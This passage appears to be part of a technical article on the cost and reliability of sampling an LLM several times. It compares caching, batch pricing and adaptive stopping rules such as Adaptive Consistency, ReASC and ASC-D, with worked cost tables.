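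Users who can wait longer pay less. Anthropic halves the price of input and output for batch requests, which it processes asynchronously, so the ten runs cost 1 dollar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same discount for batch requests to that model. For GPT-6.2 Astra and some other models, OpenAI also takes 30% off background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. For users in a hurry, Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price of Opus 5.5 and produces output up to 2.5 times as fast.

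Caching lets the provider reuse a prompt that it has already processed, and it lowers only the input cost. Suppose the question comes with 50,000 tokens of documents. These are the costs of ten runs on Opus 5.5, with the cache lasting five minutes:

| | Without caching (dollars) | With caching (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Input, first run | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Input, nine further runs | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| Output, ten runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
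| Total | 4.00 | 2.34 |

The first run costs slightly more because Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt, but later runs read it for a twentieth of that price. To benefit, the user probably has to send the first request before the other nine, since a request can only read what an earlier one has stored. For the 500-token question, caching could save less than 2 cents out of $2.02.

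### What extra runs bought on newer models

Most work on repeated sampling tries to get better answers through majority voting, a method called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) measures how much this still helps two hosted reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered questions once or up to 20 times, and a second model read the written reasoning from all the runs and picked the most consistent answer.

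On HotpotQA, 20 runs raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over a single run but used about 20 times the tokens. Loo tested this model on 250 questions, so the gain is one more correct answer. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, Flash-Lite improved up to about ten runs and got slightly worse beyond 15.

Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 98% on MATH-500. The last two columns of this table show the number of extra runs per extra right answer and what those runs would cost at 20 cents each, the price used in the worked example. The actual runs were probably shorter.

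| Runs per question | Accuracy | Extra runs per additional right answer | Cost of each additional right answer (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | | |
| 3 | 99.2% | 167 | 33 |
| 15 | 99.6% | 3,000 | 600 |

Loo concludes that extra runs can harm a model that already solves most problems, because they add occasional errors that the second model fails to filter out. The evidence for harm is thin, since a slight decline on 250 questions may be one or two answers, which is within chance. The second model may also have made mistakes that simply counting the answers would have avoided. The finding that extra runs help little at 98% accuracy is much better supported.

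The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether disagreement between the runs would have exposed the errors in the remaining 2% of answers. But it does show that finding an error by sampling costs more when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose a user asks 1,000 questions and samples nine extra runs for each, at a total cost of 1,800 dollars. If the model gets 98% right, there are 20 errors, and finding each one costs 90 dollars if the agreement score flags them all, and more if it misses some. If the model gets 60% right, there are 400 errors, and the minimum falls to 4.50 dollars each.

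### Stopping when the runs agree

To save money, a user can sample more only when the first answers differ. For example, they can run the question twice and, if the two answers don't match, run it eight more times.

Suppose the model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and a rival with probability 0.1. Two runs match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the user needs the other eight runs in 18% of cases. The average number of runs is 2 + 0.18 × 8 = 3.44, and the average cost is 69 cents instead of 2 dollars. For any set of answers with probabilities p_a, the average is

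$$\mathbb{E}[\text{runs}] = 2 + 8\,\Bigl(1 - \sum_a p_a^2\Bigr)$$

Adaptive stopping takes an average of 5.84 runs if the model is split 0.6 to 0.4 between two answers, and 9.2 runs if it gives ten different answers equally often. It therefore saves least on the questions where the model is least consistent.

Stopping when the first two runs match saves tokens but makes the score less informative. The score is then 1.0, and the user can't tell a model that always gives this answer from one that often gives another. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, its first two runs match in 52% of cases, whereas ten runs would all match in only 0.6% of cases.

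A wrong answer that recurs can also end the sampling early. Suppose the model gives the right answer 70% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time. In 9% of cases both initial runs are wrong, and the user sees full agreement on a wrong answer. Ten runs would all be wrong only about six times in a million. If a coin flip settles ties, the rule also picks the wrong answer in 14% of cases, compared with 10% for ten runs.

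If the wrong answer instead has a probability of 0.9, early stopping loses much less, because ten runs would nearly always favour it too.

Stricter stopping rules sit between the two. One is Adaptive Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. After each run, it takes the number of votes for the leading answer, v₁, and for the runner-up, v₂, and estimates the probability that the leader will stay ahead if sampling continues:

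$$P = 1 - I_{1/2}(v_1 + 1,\; v_2 + 1)$$

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistical software includes. Sampling stops when P reaches 0.95. If no run disagrees, the formula reduces to 1 − (1/2)^(v₁+1), which is 0.938 after three matching runs and 0.969 after four, so sampling stops after four. If one run disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes, which takes seven runs in all.

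The table compares the rules at 20 cents per run. The middle columns use the 0.9 to 0.1 split, and the last column uses the model that repeats a wrong answer 30% of the time.

| Rule | Average runs | Average cost (dollars) | Chance of full agreement on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten runs | 10 | 2.00 | 0.0006% |
| Two runs, then eight more if they differ | 3.44 | 0.69 | 9% |
| Adaptive Consistency, at most ten runs | 5.4 | 1.09 | 0.8% |

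In this example, Adaptive Consistency costs 40 cents more than the two-run rule and produces a false full score about a tenth as often.

Adaptive rules also take longer, because the user must see some answers before deciding whether to request more. The two-run rule needs at most two rounds of parallel requests, but with OpenAI's eight-hour window, the second might not finish until 16 hours after the start.

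### Savings with and without access to the chain

Rules that only count answers work when the chain of thought is hidden. In *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two such rules against their own method, ReASC, which also uses token probabilities. They used five ordinary open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Savings are measured against 16 runs per question, in computation estimated from the number of tokens.

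These are the results for the largest model, Gemma-3-27B. The version of ReASC shown here needs no labelled questions.

| Questions | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, 16 runs | Saved by Adaptive Consistency | Saved by ReASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6% | 97.0% | 71.4% | 78.8% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 77.6% | 82.6% | 58.4% | 65.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 35.5% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 56.2% |
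| Omni-Math (olympiad mathematics) | 37.5% | 42.9% | 34.3% | 39.8% |

Neither method lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with 16 runs, and both were sometimes slightly more accurate. As expected from the calculation above, the savings were smallest on Omni-Math, where Adaptive Consistency saved only 7% for the smallest model. The other rule, which stops when all four answers in a window match, saved between 45% and 71% on GSM8K and between 4% and 30% on Omni-Math, depending on the model.

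The same stopping rules might save more on reasoning models, which repeat their wrong answers more often, but part of that saving would come from stopping on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues didn't test reasoning models.

ReASC starts by deciding whether a single run is enough. At each token, it computes a measure called self-certainty, which is high when the model gives most of the probability to a few tokens:

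$$c_i = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\log p_i(w)$$

V is the model's whole vocabulary. Like DeepConf, the program averages this measure over sliding windows and scores the response by the mean of the lowest 10% of those averages. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program accepts the answer. With 128 labelled questions to set the threshold, Gemma-3-27B needed one run on 61% of the GSM8K questions and got 98.6% of those right.

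For the remaining questions, ReASC applies Adaptive Consistency with weighted votes. A run whose score is z standard deviations above the average counts as max(1, e^{0.7z}) votes, so a run one standard deviation above average counts as about two votes, and no run counts as less than one. In one example from the paper, this weighting reduced the number of runs needed for a decision from seven to four.

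Users can't apply ReASC to a hidden chain, because its self-certainty score needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step. They could still use the same approach by accepting a single answer when the model's stated confidence is above a threshold and sampling more otherwise. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and users would need labelled questions to set the threshold, since stated confidence tends to be too high.

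The selective-sampling method in *Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also begins with one complete chain. A program splits the chain into sentences and computes 32 features for each. Some are numeric, such as the probability the model would give each answer option if it stopped there, and others describe the wording, such as the number of hedging words. A small neural network takes the sequence as input and estimates the probability that the answer is right. If the estimate is too low, the program samples up to ten chains and stops once enough of them agree.

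Xiong and colleagues trained a separate network for each of five open models, including the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, on one set of medical exam questions. They tested the networks on that set and three others, all multiple-choice. Compared with always sampling ten chains, the method used 71.7% fewer tokens and was 0.41 points less accurate, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.58.

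Much of this saving doesn't require the chain of thought. Xiong and colleagues also tested dynamic voting, which uses only the answers and samples until enough of them agree. Their own method used 36.6% fewer tokens than dynamic voting. If their method used 28.3% of the tokens of full sampling, dynamic voting used about 0.283 / 0.634 = 45%, a saving of roughly 55%. This is approximate because both percentages are averages.

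The full method needs both the text of the chain and token probabilities, so it doesn't work with a hidden chain. On gpt-oss-20b, it needed 805 tokens per question. A version that used only the numeric features needed 884, and one that used only the wording features needed 911, at nearly the same accuracy. Either kind of feature therefore works almost as well as both, but a user of a hosted model doesn't have access to either one.

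The chains in this test were short. Most questions took under a thousand tokens, including any resampling, and it is unclear whether the savings would be similar with chains of 10,000 tokens. Xiong and colleagues used 500 labelled questions per set to choose the acceptance threshold, which ranged from 0.20 on a set of mathematical questions to 0.80 on a general one. At 20 cents per run, answering 500 questions once each would cost 100 dollars.

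### How many runs identify the model's usual answer

Counting rules stop when the leading answer looks safe, but some users may want a guarantee that it is the one the model gives most often. That can take many runs. If the top two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the user accepts an error probability δ, any method that sees only the answers needs about

$$N \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p_1 \ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2} + p_2 \ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}}$$

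runs on average. This is a limit for very small δ, so it gives only a rough idea at δ = 0.05, and real methods need more.

| Top two answers | Runs at δ = 0.05 | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 8 | 1.60 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 36 | 7 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 149 | 30 |

*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) derives ways to reduce this number. Its method, ASC-D, uses the probabilities that the model gives to all the answer options at the end of each run, without reading the chain of thought. A run that ends with 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B therefore counts as weaker evidence for A than one that ends with 0.9 and 0.05.

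The method works like a series of bets. For each pair of options, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on A being the more frequent answer. If a run gives A the probability θ_A and B the probability θ_B, the wealth changes by the factor

$$1 + \lambda\,(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

If A isn't more frequent, the wealth doesn't tend to grow, so a large value is strong evidence that A is more frequent. With four options and δ = 0.05, sampling stops when the leading option's wealth against each of the other three reaches 3/0.05 = 60. The best λ isn't known in advance, so the program averages the wealth over several values of λ.

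Huang and colleagues compared ASC-D with two methods that use only the answers, PPR-1v1 and CITE-4, on 90 multiple-choice questions. They used 256 stored runs of Qwen3-1.7B per question and flattened the answer probabilities to narrow the gap between the top two options. The table shows the average number of runs each method needed at 95% confidence.

| Average gap between the top two options | ASC-D | PPR-1v1 | CITE-4 |
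|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 25 | 46 | 58 |
| 0.42 | 28 | 99 | 114 |
| 0.21 | 42 | 381 | 404 |
| 0.10 | 77 | 1,733 | 1,712 |

When the chain is hidden, a user can use only the methods in the last two columns unless the provider returns log-probabilities. At 20 cents per run, they cost from $9 to more than $340 per question. They certify only which answer the model gives most often, and in this test the certified answers were right 71% to 73% of the time.

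ASC-D's advantage would probably be smaller for a reasoning model than in the table. If a chain ends with nearly all the probability on one option, the probabilities add little to the answer itself, and Huang and colleagues prove that the advantage then disappears. Without the artificial flattening, the gain was small for Qwen3-1.7B. Within 128 runs, ASC-D certified the most frequent answer in 90.8% of trials and CITE-4 in 89.3%. The gain was much larger for Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary model, at 56.6% compared with 37.5%.

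ASC-D also needs a fixed list of possible answers and a probability for each, which hosted reasoning models rarely return. Some interfaces have returned only the log-probability of the chosen token, which would allow a weaker version of the method. In a simulation with a gap of 0.10, that version needed 445 runs on average, compared with 188 for the full method and 908 for CITE-4.

### Cheap runs to check an expensive answer

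A user could also save money by making the extra runs shorter. Suppose a high-effort answer takes 10,000 tokens and costs 20 cents, while a low-effort one takes 1,000 tokens and costs 2 cents. The user could get one high-effort answer and ten low-effort ones, then use the share of low-effort answers that match the high-effort one as its confidence score. This would cost 40 cents, compared with 2 dollars for ten high-effort answers.

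None of the experiments described here tested this score. Podolak and Verma's comparison at equal token use comes closest, but it used short answers to rank answers given without reasoning, not an answer reached by reasoning.

Low and high reasoning effort produce different distributions of answers. If the ten low-effort runs contradict the high-effort answer, the longer reasoning may have corrected an error or introduced one. On questions that need long reasoning, the low-effort runs may disagree with the high-effort answer because that answer is right. On factual questions, where extra thinking adds few right answers, the two distributions are probably closer, and the low-effort runs may be more informative.

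A user could test whether the score works for a given kind of question by computing the AUROC of the matching share on 100 questions whose answers they already know. At the prices above, one high-effort run and ten low-effort runs per question would cost 40 dollars in total, while ten high-effort runs per question would cost 200 dollars. A trained outside judge such as Pinocchio needs no extra runs of the reasoning model, but it does need labelled answers for its training.
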